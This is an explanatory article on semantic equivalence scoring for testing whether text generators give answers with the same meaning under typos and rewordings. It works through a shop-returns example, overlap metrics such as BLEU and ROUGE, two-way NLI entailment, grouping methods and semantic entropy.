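# Semantic equivalence scoring as a test of robustness for text generators

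## Why the robustness of a text generator has to be judged by meaning

Semantic equivalence scoring tests whether a text generator keeps giving the same answer when its input changes in ways that should not matter. A tester asks the system a question, alters the question slightly, asks it again, and has a program score how close the two answers are in meaning. Most text generators today are large language models, which are neural networks that produce free text piece by piece in response to an input, or prompt. Users misspell words, reorder clauses and choose different synonyms. If a misspelling can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, anyone who relies on the system needs to know how often that happens.

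Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance when conditions change. For a speech recogniser, the changed condition might be background noise, and for an image classifier, it might be poor light. For a text generator, it is usually a change to the input, such as a typo or a rewording, that should not affect the meaning of a correct answer. Such a change is called a perturbation.

"Keeps its level of performance" is too loose to test, and the two usual ways to tighten it are called stability and sensitivity. Stability requires the output to stay the same under the perturbation, while sensitivity requires it to stay within a stated distance of the original output. If a model estimates house prices from a written description and the street name contains a typo, stability would require the same price to the last cent, while sensitivity might allow a difference of one percent.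 ISO/IEC (2025) uses both words in roughly this way in a draft standard on testing neural networks. Research on language models more often uses "sensitivity" for a fault, the tendency of results to change with the phrasing of the prompt. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes a metric of that name, which Errica and colleagues introduced alongside another called consistency.

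For free text, stability means that two answers have the same meaning, even if their words differ. But most tools that check this return a degree of similarity, so in practice the tester chooses how far the second answer may be from the first in meaning and checks that it stays within that limit.

### A question about returns

A customer asks a shop's assistant, "Can I return an opened item after two weeks?" The assistant replies, "Yes, opened items can be returned within 30 days." This is the baseline answer. The tester then asks the question again with two typos ("Can I retrun an opend item after two weeks?") and gets a variant answer. Here are seven variant answers that a text generator might produce.

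| Variant | Answer to the misspelled question | Difference from the baseline answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, you have 30 days to return a product you have opened. | Plain paraphrase |
| B | No, opened items cannot be returned. | "No" for "yes" |
| C | Yes, opened items can be returned within 90 days. | Another number |
| D | Yes, opened items can be returned within 30 days with a receipt. | A condition added |
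| E | Yes. | No time limit |
| F | Yes, opened items can be returned within four weeks and two days. | The same period in other units |
| G | I'm sorry, but I can't help with questions about returns. | A refusal |

### Where exact comparison stops working

A classifier's robustness can be tested by checking whether its output stays the same when the input changes slightly. If a program labels product reviews "positive" or "negative", for example, we can add a typo to a review and compare the two labels. The same check works for a multiple-choice question, where the output is a letter.

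Elazar and colleagues turned this check into a consistency measure in 2021. Suppose *n* versions of a prompt with the same meaning produce outputs *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. Consistency is then the share of ordered pairs whose members are identical:

Cons = (1 / (n(n − 1))) · Σ 1[yᵢ = yⱼ], summed over all i ≠ j,

where 1[yᵢ = yⱼ] is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. If three of four outputs match and the fourth differs, 6 of the 12 ordered pairs match and consistency is 0.5.

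Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* that, when the outputs are sentences, the equality check counts "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite" as a complete mismatch, even though they say much the same thing. In the returns case, the baseline answer scores 0 against both the paraphrase A and the flat denial B. Raj and colleagues kept the averaging but replaced the equality check with a function *s*(yᵢ, yⱼ) that measures how far two outputs agree in meaning. Semantic equivalence scoring is based on that substitution, and most of its difficulties come from the choice of *s*.

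Rigid comparison can badly distort a robustness result. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven language models on six benchmarks, each under 12 differently worded prompt templates, and marked the answers in two ways. The conventional automatic method extracts an answer by fixed rules or compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options. In the other method, a second language model judged whether the response matched the correct answer in meaning. Most of the apparent fragility came from the conventional marking. For Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the templates was 0.28 under conventional marking and 0.005 under the judge. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30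 to 0.92.

Among the six benchmarks, the exception was MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Its conventional marking included software that simplifies expressions and checks whether they are algebraically equal, and the two methods gave nearly the same rank correlation, 0.959 and 0.965. Strict comparison works where a program can reduce every acceptable answer to a standard form, but there is no such form for a sentence about a shop's returns policy.

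Even for very short answers, the measured damage depends on how the answers are compared. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 language models on reworded benchmark items. One benchmark was SQuAD, in which the model finds the answer to a question in a passage. When synonyms replaced words in the text, GPT-5-mini lost 4.0 percentage points on exact match, 3.5 on a score for shared words, and 1.6 on a learned score that gives credit for paraphrases, although all three were applied to the same answers. The smallest drop is not necessarily the most accurate, because a score that gives partial credit to a paraphrase may also give it to a wrong answer that resembles the right one.

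### Counting shared words does not solve it

Counting shared words is a compromise between exact matching and judging meaning. Two scores that do this have long been standard. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, measures how many of the output's n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) also occur in a reference text, and penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summarisation, emphasises how much of the reference appears in the output. In a robustness test, the reference would be the baseline answer.

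In a hand count of the returns case, variant A, the paraphrase, shares 4 of its 12 words with the baseline answer. Variant B, which denies that returns are possible, shares 4 of its 6, and variant C, which gives the wrong number of days, shares 8 of its 9. The order is the same for two-word runs, with 1 of 11 shared for A, 2 of 5 for B and 6 of 8 for C. Any cut-off on these counts that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the denial and the wrong deadline.

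Experiments on real systems give similar results. Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation*, took the output of four systems that translate German sign language into text, had a language model paraphrase it, and scored both versions against the human translations. For the best system, BLEU fell from 28.2 to 12.7 and ROUGE from 50.3 to 40.5. BLEU also fell by more than half for the other three. BLEURT, a score from a neural network trained to predict human ratings, went from 0.597 to 0.604. Because BLEURT is also an automatic score, this does not prove that every paraphrase kept its meaning, but a loss of meaning large enough to halve BLEU should have lowered BLEURT too.

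*RECOM* (2026) compared five open models' answers to 11,528 Reddit questions with reference answers. BLEU-1, which measures single-word overlap, was between 21.1% and 22.6% for the genuine answers and between 15.6% and 17.6% for randomly mismatched texts. The genuine answers scored higher for every model, so BLEU-1 separates relevant from irrelevant text on average. But most of the overlap was present even when the texts were unrelated, which leaves only a few points of the scale to show whether an answer has the right meaning.

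*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) argued that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) criticizes ROUGE on the same grounds, giving the example of a factually correct summary that scores below another because it uses synonyms. Using either score to test robustness would cause systematic errors, which are worse than noise. A text generator that rephrases freely and correctly would look less robust than one that repeats its sentence with a single wrong figure.

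### The test in five steps

With a scorer that responds to meaning in place of one that counts words, the procedure is short.

1. Perturb the input. The tester takes a set of ordinary inputs and makes an altered copy of each, for instance by swapping neighbouring letters or substituting synonyms.
2. Collect the output pair. The text generator answers both inputs, which gives a baseline answer *b* and a variant answer *v*.
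3. Score the pair. A scorer takes both answers and returns a number *s*(*b*, *v*) for how close they are in meaning, or a label such as "equivalent".
4. Apply the cut-off. If the score is at or above a chosen value *t*, the pair counts as equivalent. If it is lower, the pair is a failure.
5. Count the failures. With 500 pairs and 20 failures the failure rate is 4%, and the tester compares it with a limit fixed beforehand.

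Every step can introduce errors, starting with the perturbation of the input. Kostić and colleagues found that synonym substitution lowered accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by an average of 7.72 percentage points, compared with 1.64 for changes of sentence structure. They intended their changes to preserve the truth of every statement, but in their printed example, the answer option "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of Abraham Maslow's theory, became "Ladder of necessities", and "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". A well-informed human might hesitate over those too. Some of the 7.72 points may therefore reflect changes in the questions' meaning, and a tester who doesn't check the perturbations will wrongly blame the text generator for such cases.

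The second step can also mislead because text generators normally choose each next piece of text partly at random, so two answers can differ even when the input is unchanged. Kostić and colleagues set the temperature, the parameter that controls this randomness, to 0 so that differences between answers would come from the rewording.

The procedure compares the two answers with each other, not with a correct answer. This is a large practical advantage because nobody has to write reference answers for thousands of questions, but it also lets a system pass if it gives the same wrong answer twice. Raj and colleagues found that consistency and accuracy did not appear to be correlated in the models they tested, so a low failure rate is not evidence that the answers are right.

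Where correct answers exist, measuring accuracy before and after the perturbation is a sound method, but average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people check Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the ARC-Challenge questions under all 12 prompt templates. For 86% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other seven questions (14%), whether the model was right depended on the wording of the prompt, although its accuracy over the whole benchmark hardly changed between templates. Customers see individual answers, and comparing answers in pairs can detect changes at that level.

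### Tokens, embeddings and cosine similarity

The scorers used in the third step are mostly neural networks themselves, and three notions recur in accounts of how they work.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks drawn from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while a misspelled one tends to break into several. This is one plausible reason why typos affect language models, since two strings that look almost identical to a person can become quite different sequences of tokens.

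An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a neural network uses to represent a token, a sentence or a longer text. Training adjusts the numbers so that pieces of text used in similar ways get similar lists. "Item" and "product" should therefore have similar embeddings even though they are spelled differently. In most current networks, a token's embedding also depends on the words around it, so "return" gets different numbers in "return a product" and "tax return".

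Cosine similarity compares two embeddings by treating each as an arrow and taking the cosine of the angle between them. For embeddings *u* and *v* the formula is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of the arrow. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) the sum of products is 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A scorer can apply this once to the embeddings of two whole answers, or token by token, as BERTScore does.

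### Which of the seven are failures?

Before a tester can judge a scorer, someone has to decide what it should report for variants A to G, and some of these cases are hard to decide. Variant D adds a condition that the baseline answer did not mention. The condition would matter a great deal to a customer who has lost the receipt, but the two answers do not directly contradict each other. Variant E answers the customer's question but omits the deadline. Variant F gives the right period in an unusual form that takes a little arithmetic to check. Variant G contains nothing false about the policy but does not help the customer. Two careful people could apply different, reasonable ideas of "the same answer" to this list, and they would then get different failure rates for the same text generator even if no scorer made a mistake.

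## When two texts count as having the same meaning

People who disagree about variants D and E may be using different relations between texts. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty, treats sameness of meaning as a relation that the researcher supplies from outside the model. An entailment classifier, a language model acting as judge and a similarity between embeddings each provide such a relation. A tester who picks a scorer is also choosing a relation, often without noticing.

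### Five relations

*Mutual entailment* is the closest to logic. Text A entails text B if B must be true whenever A is true, and mutual entailment holds when each text entails the other. Let W(b) be the set of possible worlds (ways things might be) in which the baseline answer is true, and W(v) the corresponding set for the variant answer. Mutual entailment requires W(b) = W(v). *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses this relation but attaches the question to each answer before comparing them, because the single word "Paris." is not a statement and entails nothing on its own. As replies to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris." and "The capital of France is Paris." entail each other.

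Two texts give the *same answer to the question asked* if they settle that question in the same way, whatever else they contain. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers". The two phrases mean different things, but they are interchangeable as answers to "What types of teachers are retiring the most?" *PEDANTS* (2024) has the pair "Her boyfriend" and "Kristy's boyfriend", which match only because the question mentions Kristy. Some scorers therefore take the question as input along with the answers.

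Two texts have the *same topic*, or high similarity, when they are about the same things in much the same way. Scorers that compare embeddings measure something close to this. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) grouped responses as sharing a meaning when the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeded 0.75, a threshold based on an internal evaluation by native speakers. High similarity is evidence of shared meaning but doesn't guarantee it, since a statement and its denial also share a topic.

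Two answers have the *same acceptability* when both are good. A judge can check each answer separately against the facts and the asker's needs, without comparing the two texts.

*Same practical effect* depends on whether a reader of one text would benefit from the other. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), which tests how varied language models' outputs are, counts two outputs as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this definition, two retellings of a story with the same plot and different character names have the same effect, although they do not entail each other. Conversely, an English sentence and its exact French translation entail each other, but a customer who reads no French would benefit from seeing the English. People can judge this relation intuitively, but it is harder for machines. A classifier that Zhang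 and colleagues trained on 1,000 labelled pairs agreed with the human label on 79 of 100 new pairs.

Some verdicts on the seven variants depend on the shop's real policy, which we assume is to take back opened items for 30 days without requiring a receipt.

| Variant | Mutual entailment | Same answer to the question | Same topic | Both acceptable | Same practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
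| A (paraphrase) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B ("No") | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| C (90 days) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| D (receipt) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| E ("Yes.") | No | Yes | Yes, read with the question | Yes | No |
| F (four weeks and two days) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G (refusal) | No | No | Yes | No | No |

None of the seven pairs fails when judged by topic, two fail by the question asked, four by acceptability, and five by either mutual entailment or practical effect. C agrees with the baseline that two weeks is not too late, which answers the question asked, but it gets the deadline wrong by two months. E contains no error but fails mutual entailment, because the baseline entails "Yes." while "Yes." does not entail a 30-day limit. A scorer that requires mutual entailment therefore puts E's harmless omission in the same class as C's harmful error, and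 a scorer that checks only the answer to the question asked misses C's error.

Instructions to judges sometimes mix these relations. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how an agent's memory affects the variety of its responses, gives its judge the user-benefit definition but also says to count outputs as equivalent whenever they answer the question equivalently, regardless of additional explanations. A judge applying both rules to E would have to call it different, because the customer learns a deadline from the baseline, and also equivalent, because both answers are "yes".

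### What linguists count as a paraphrase

Researchers have struggled for decades to define paraphrase, and *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) reports that they still have no universally accepted definition. Bhagat and Hovy review the positions in *What Is a Paraphrase?* (2013). At one extreme, they cite Clark's (1992) view that any two forms in a language contrast in meaning, which would leave no true synonyms. Hirst (2003) described paraphrase as talking about the same situation in a different way, with room for differences of evaluation, connotation and viewpoint.

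Bhagat and Hovy use the term *quasi-paraphrase* for texts that convey approximately the same meaning in different words, and they list 25 operations that produce one. Some are harmless in most robustness tests. For example, "seat 40 students" and "cram in 40 students" can describe the same school buses, although the second implies disapproval. Treating others as equivalent would hide serious errors. Bhagat and Hovy count "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" as a quasi-paraphrase of "Google bought YouTube", and accept "about 25" soldiers killed for "at least 23".

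Two annotators judged ten sentence pairs for each operation. On average, they accepted 95% of the approximate numbers, 80% of the changes of modality (such as adding "might") and 70% of the replacements of an event with its possible future effect. Their agreement was 0.66 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample is small, and the annotators judged paraphrase in general rather than whether someone could safely act on either version.

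*Reluctant Paraphrase* gives a looser logical definition that requires entailment in only one direction. Two sentences count as paraphrases if one is true in every world where the other is true. Variants D and E both qualify, since a shop that takes returns unconditionally also takes them with a receipt. This definition suits an editor who is shortening a text, but in a robustness test it would let a text generator drop any detail and still pass.

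Bhagat and Hovy conclude that the usefulness of a paraphrase probably depends on the application. A tester can make that dependence explicit by listing the points that an answer has to get right. For each point *p*, let *b*(*p*) be what the baseline answer states about it and *v*(*p*) what the variant answer states, with "nothing" as a possible value. The two answers are equivalent with respect to the list if *b*(*p*) = *v*(*p*) for every point on it. If the only point is whether the customer can still return the item after two weeks, then A, C, D, E and F pass. If the list also includes the deadline, C and E fail. If the conditions of return are added as well, D fails too, leaving A and F. When the list covers everything that either text states, equivalence amounts to mutual entailment.

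Semantic equivalence below means mutual entailment with the question taken into account, unless the tester has stated a shorter list of points.

Careful wording helps human judges too. Bulian and colleagues first asked raters whether the second answer could be used in place of the first, which often confused them. In the final version, they deliberately avoided the word "equivalence" and asked whether the second answer would give someone asking the question at least the same information, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. With that wording, two randomly chosen ratings of the same example agreed 92% of the time. The answers were short phrases from Wikipedia passages, and agreement could well be lower for answers several paragraphs long.

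### Added detail, hedges and implicature

Added detail is the most common hard case. Bulian and colleagues handle it with an asymmetric relation, in which a candidate answer passes if it is equivalent to the reference or improves on it. For a question about acquired causes of immunodeficiency, "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" can therefore replace the reference "HIV/AIDS". This asymmetry makes sense when the reference is known to be correct, but a baseline answer may be wrong, and any detail added in the variant is also a detail missing from the baseline. If the original question had produced "Yes." and the misspelled one the full sentence, an asymmetric rule would count the change as an improvement, but if the two answers were swapped, it would count the change as a loss.

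Ignoring all additions is simpler but riskier. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) asked annotators to judge whether an answer conveyed the same meaning as the reference "regardless of additional details". Under that instruction, the receipt in variant D could count as a detail, although it decides whether some customers get their money back. The grammatical role of a phrase doesn't show how important it is either. *ParaCotta* (2022), a collection of machine-made paraphrases, treats the loss of "this year" from a forecast about the US market as a missing minor detail, and "within 30 days" is the same kind of phrase.

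A looser standard suits long answers better. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) abandoned mutual entailment for longer texts because even very similar ones almost always differ in some small respect, so a strict comparison would mark nearly all of them as distinct. For a three-paragraph answer, checking for a list of required points is probably the only workable strict test.

Hedging changes how firmly a text asserts something. "Opened items can probably be returned within 30 days" may be true at a shop that refuses them, so it does not entail the baseline. Bhagat and Hovy would accept it as a quasi-paraphrase. But a customer facing a long trip to the shop might phone first after reading the hedged version and not after reading the baseline. It seems right to include the degree of confidence in the list of points when users act on it, as with medical or legal information, and to omit it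 when "probably" only affects tone.

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without stating it. Suppose the assistant had answered the question about opened items with "Unopened items can be returned within 30 days." That could be true even if the baseline is also true, but a customer would take this answer as a "no". *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) notes that pragmatic enrichment, which means adding what the context implies to the literal meaning of the words, can change whether two texts appear equivalent.

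Variant C depends on the same effect. Taken literally, C entails the baseline, because a shop that accepts returns within 90 days also accepts them within 30. The two conflict only because readers take "within 30 days" to rule out later returns. A tester who wants C to fail for contradicting the baseline needs a scorer that applies the same interpretation.

Judges can also infer too much. When the question is why Veronica breaks up with Dante, *PEDANTS* treats "he was trying to get back together with Caitlin" as equivalent to "she was informed Dante's planned date with Caitlin". The inference is reasonable, but the first answer reports what Dante did and the second reports what Veronica learned. If a generator switched from one to the other after a typo, a careful tester might want to detect the change.

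### Good answers that are not equivalent

If a user asks an assistant to recommend three restaurants, it may name three good ones. If the same request contains a typo, it may name three others that are just as good. No sensible definition makes the two lists equivalent, since a reader of one would learn something from the other. An equivalence test therefore counts the pair as a failure, even though the typo did not make the answer worse.

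Zhang and colleagues collected prompts of this kind, such as "List a capital city in Africa", and took ten answers to each unaltered prompt from each of 20 models. On average, the ten answers from Claude 3 Opus fell into 2.04 functionally different groups, those from GPT-4o into 2.88, and those from the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B into 6.74. Even two groups are enough to spoil an equivalence test, because a tester would record failures without having altered the prompt. If nine answers fall into one group and one into the other, 9 of the 45 pairs are non-equivalent, or 20%. An even split gives 25 of 45, or 56%.

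The test also rewards the wrong behaviour on such prompts. An assistant that always recommends the same three restaurants gets a perfect result, but Zhang and colleagues regard this kind of repetition as a defect. They even tried rewording the prompt to get more varied answers, and robustness testers use the same rewording as a perturbation.

One option is to restrict the test to tasks with a single correct answer. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a robustness benchmark, builds this restriction into its definition of a harmless perturbation, which must neither change the expected correct answer nor remove information needed to reach it. It uses six multiple-choice benchmarks, a set of mathematics word problems and a set of programming problems. The restriction may exclude fewer real prompts than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues had to filter a collection of a million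 real ChatGPT conversations heavily to find open-ended prompts because, they wrote, the vast majority did not allow several valid answers.

Semantic equivalence scoring leaves out recommendations, advice, creative writing and many summaries, though a text generator can fail on those too. A typo in the prompt might lead it to recommend a restaurant that closed years ago. For such tasks, the tester can judge separately whether each answer is acceptable, which requires a standard of quality and someone to apply it, or can check only the parts that have a definite answer. For example, the tester can check whether every restaurant on a list is open on Mondays and within the stated budget, even when there is no single correct choice of restaurants.

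Entailment may not be the right way to compare outputs, even when there is a definite answer to whether they are equivalent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) studied outputs that call software functions, where two calls are equivalent if they invoke the same functions with equivalent arguments. It computed uncertainty scores by grouping equivalent outputs, then measured how well the scores ranked wrong outputs above right ones, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect. Ranking performance was 0.60 when outputs were grouped by entailment and 0.75 when they were grouped by exact match. The comparison covered one model and one set of tasks.

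### Near-equivalence does not carry along a chain

In mathematics, an equivalence relation has three properties. Applied to texts, the first is that every text is equivalent to itself. The second is that if *x* is equivalent to *y*, then *y* is equivalent to *x*. The third, transitivity, is that if *x* is equivalent to *y* and *y* to *z*, then *x* is equivalent to *z*. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) points out that such a relation is necessary and sufficient for sorting texts into non-overlapping groups.

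Mutual entailment is reflexive, symmetric and transitive in theory, but the scorers that approximate it do not have all three properties. For example, a returns period could be stated as "30 days", "about a month", "four to five weeks" or "35 days". A tolerant scorer could reasonably pass each neighbouring pair, since a month is roughly 30 days, four to five weeks is roughly a month, and 35 days is exactly five weeks. It should still reject "30 days" against "35 days", because a customer who comes on day 33 gets a refund only under the 35-day policy. If it also passes "30 days" with "four to five weeks", because 30 days lies within that range, and rejects "about a month" with "35 days", then four of the six pairs pass.

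Greedy grouping takes the answers one at a time and puts each into the first existing group it matches, or starts a new group if it matches none. Kuhn and colleagues compare each new answer only with the first member of each group, which would be safe if matching were transitive. The connected-components method compares every pair of answers, links those that match, and groups all answers connected by a chain of links. *Intent Factored Generation* uses this method because the judgments of its prompted language model may not be transitive.

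| Method | Groups | Pairs that share a group |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, starting from "30 days" and going up the chain | "30 days", "about a month", "four to five weeks" / "35 days" | 3 of 6 |
| Greedy, starting from "35 days" and going down the chain | "35 days", "four to five weeks" / "about a month", "30 days" | 2 of 6 |
| Greedy, with "four to five weeks" first | All four together | 6 of 6 |
| Connected components, any order | All four together | 6 of 6 |

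The scorer gives the same verdicts in every row. Zhang and colleagues compare each new answer with a randomly chosen member of every group, so results can vary even when the order is fixed. When the answers are taken in order up the chain, "35 days" joins the other three if the random choice is "four to five weeks", a one-in-three chance. Grouping by connected components removes the dependence on order and chance, but one vague answer in the middle is enough to merge two conflicting deadlines.

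Any cut-off on cosine similarity can count two texts as equivalent to a third but not to each other. At a similarity of 0.75, the angle between two embeddings is about 41 degrees. If two texts are each at that angle from a third, on opposite sides, they are about 83 degrees apart. Their similarity is then 2 × 0.75² − 1 = 0.125, which is almost unrelated on that scale. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their grouping can also depend on the order in which texts are compared, though they saw no noticeable problem in practice. Their test questions had mostly short factual answers, where borderline cases should be less common than in open-ended advice.

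The problem arises only when a tester groups several variant answers to one question. The tester can avoid it by comparing each answer directly with the baseline. In the example, "about a month" and "four to five weeks" would pass against "30 days", and "35 days" would fail. The baseline has to stay fixed, because a tester who replaces it with the latest accepted answer after every software update could see the deadline move from 30 days to 35 in three steps, each of which passes.

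## Testing equivalence by entailment in both directions

Comparing a variant answer with a fixed baseline requires a program that can estimate whether each text entails the other. The usual tool is a natural language inference (NLI) model, a neural network that labels an ordered pair of texts, called the premise and the hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise entails the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if the premise does neither.

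### What an NLI model computes

An NLI model takes both texts as one sequence of tokens with a separator between them, so it can relate "cannot" in the hypothesis to "can" in the premise. It returns three probabilities that add up to 1. With the baseline answer as premise and variant B as hypothesis, a good model might return 0.01 for entailment, 0.02 for neutral and 0.97 for contradiction. Testers usually take the label with the highest probability, but they can also use the entailment probability as a graded score.

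The model learns these labels from examples. Kuhn and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model, that was further trained on MNLI, a set of several hundred thousand sentence pairs. Crowd workers built MNLI by reading a sentence and writing three more: one that had to be true given the first, one that might be true, and one that had to be false.

That history matters for a robustness test in two ways. First, a network can learn the workers' habits. If people often produce a false sentence by adding "not", the network can learn to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction without using the premise. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) cites earlier studies in which systems did well on MNLI and a similar collection, SNLI, by relying on such artefacts instead of reasoning. Second, chatbot prose differs from the training pairs. A chatbot may greet the customer, restate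 the question, give the policy in three sentences and offer more help. Phrases such as "Happy to help!" are neither true nor false, but they still become part of the hypothesis.

Some newer NLI models are trained on more varied data. In *Revisiting NLI*, Balamurali and Cheng (2025) used a DeBERTa model trained on 885,242 pairs from 33 datasets, including one that crowd workers and a language model wrote together. Broader training should help with unfamiliar text, but testers still need to check the model on answers like the ones they are testing.

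### Strict and loose verdicts

The two-way test runs the NLI model twice on each output pair, once with the baseline as premise and once with the variant. In the strict form, which Kuhn and colleagues use, the pair counts as equivalent only if both labels are "entailment". In the loosest form, the pair passes unless either label is "contradiction".

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) relaxed the requirement of entailment in both directions for part of their work in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They required entailment in at least one direction and no contradiction in either, because their DeBERTa model missed slightly more entailments than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did.

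The table gives the labels an ideal model would return for five of the variants if it took the words literally and read each answer as a reply to the customer's question.

| Variant | Baseline as premise | Variant as premise | Strict | One entailment, no contradiction | No contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (paraphrase) | Entailment | Entailment | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B ("No") | Contradiction | Contradiction | Fail | Fail | Fail |
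| D (receipt) | Entailment | Neutral | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| E ("Yes.") | Entailment | Neutral | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| G (refusal) | Neutral | Neutral | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Row D is the least certain. The baseline entails it only if D is read literally, and most customers would read "with a receipt" as "only with a receipt". A model trained on human labels could therefore return neutral or even contradiction.

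"No contradiction" is a poor rule by itself because a refusal such as G passes it. G makes no claim about the returns policy, so it can't contradict an answer that does. A text generator that refused every misspelled question would pass every time. Requiring at least one entailment makes these refusals fail.

No version of the test separates D from E. The strict version fails both and the looser ones pass both, because the labels don't show which missing detail would hurt a customer. Farquhar and colleagues met the same problem with dates. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". Strict grouping separated these answers, although the researchers thought the difference was probably irrelevant to that question. The looser rule would have grouped them together, since the full date entails the year, but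 it would also accept an answer that left the day out of a tax deadline.

Graded scores involve the same choice. Suppose the model gives an entailment probability of 0.95 from the baseline to E and 0.10 from E to the baseline. The final score could be the larger value (0.95), the mean (0.525) or the smaller value (0.10). *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) uses the larger value to check whether an explanation is compatible with a reference, and states that this is not meant as a strict test of equivalence. Only the smaller value gives a strict test, because it is high only when both probabilities are high.

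### Joining the question to each answer

Variant E gets the labels in the table only if the scorer attaches the question to each answer, as Kuhn and colleagues do. Given the answers alone, an NLI model would probably return neutral in both directions. Attaching the question makes the premise "Can I return an opened item after two weeks? Yes, opened items can be returned within 30 days." and the hypothesis "Can I return an opened item after two weeks? Yes." The question also makes clear what words such as "it" and "they" refer to.

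A robustness test has two versions of the question, the original and the misspelled one, and it is safer to put the original in front of both answers. If each answer keeps its own question, the typos enter the scorer's input, and the tester can't tell whether a failure comes from the text generator or from an NLI model that mishandled "retrun". Using the original for both assumes that the perturbation didn't change the question's meaning. If a rewording turned "opened item" into "open-box item", which shops often treat as a separate category, attaching the original question would hide the change.

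Putting a long question before two short answers might push the labels towards entailment, because most of the premise and hypothesis is then identical. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found that an NLI model often gave high entailment probabilities to hypotheses that merely shared words with the premise, including the unfinished sentence "Bar is at". A tester can check for this effect by scoring a few dozen answer pairs, already known to match or differ in meaning, with and without the question.

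### The grouping algorithm behind the test

Kuhn and colleagues developed the two-way test to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answer. They sampled several answers to one question, usually ten, and sorted them into groups by the greedy method described earlier, which compares each new answer with the first member of each group in turn. For each comparison, they ran the NLI model once in each direction, and an answer joined a group only if both labels were "entailment".

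If all ten answers mean the same thing, the procedure needs nine comparisons, or 18 runs of the NLI model. If all ten differ in meaning, it needs 45 comparisons, or 90 runs.

The result feeds into a measure called semantic entropy. If *p*(*c*) is the probability that the model gives an answer from group *c*, then

SE = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*), summed over all groups.

In an example from the paper, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two, with a combined probability of 0.9, lowers the entropy to 0.33, which better describes a model that puts most of its probability on one answer. When the probabilities are not available, Farquhar and colleagues use the share of sampled answers in each group instead.

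High semantic entropy suggests that an answer may be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and tasks, and measured how often a wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a right one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 on this measure, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without regard to meaning.

### When the two answers come from different prompts

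Semantic entropy measures the random variation in meaning between answers to an unchanged question. This variation can be large, and in a robustness test it can obscure the effect of altering the question. When Kuhn and colleagues took ten answers to each trivia question, the answers fell into an average of 1.89 groups by meaning for questions the model got right and 3.89 for those it got wrong. Unless the generator runs without randomness, the tester needs to score repeated answers to the unaltered question as a baseline.

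Farquhar and colleagues suggested extending their method to rephrased questions but did not test the extension. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave each model ten differently worded prompts for every pairing of a topic with a viewpoint, but they grouped the six answers to each prompt separately.

A labelling error also does more damage in a robustness test than in a semantic entropy estimate. If ten answers all mean the same thing and the NLI model wrongly puts one in a separate group, the semantic entropy computed from each group's share of the answers rises from 0 to 0.33. Ten different meanings would give 2.30, so the question still looks like one the generator can answer. In a robustness test, the same mistake on a single output pair turns a pass into a failure.

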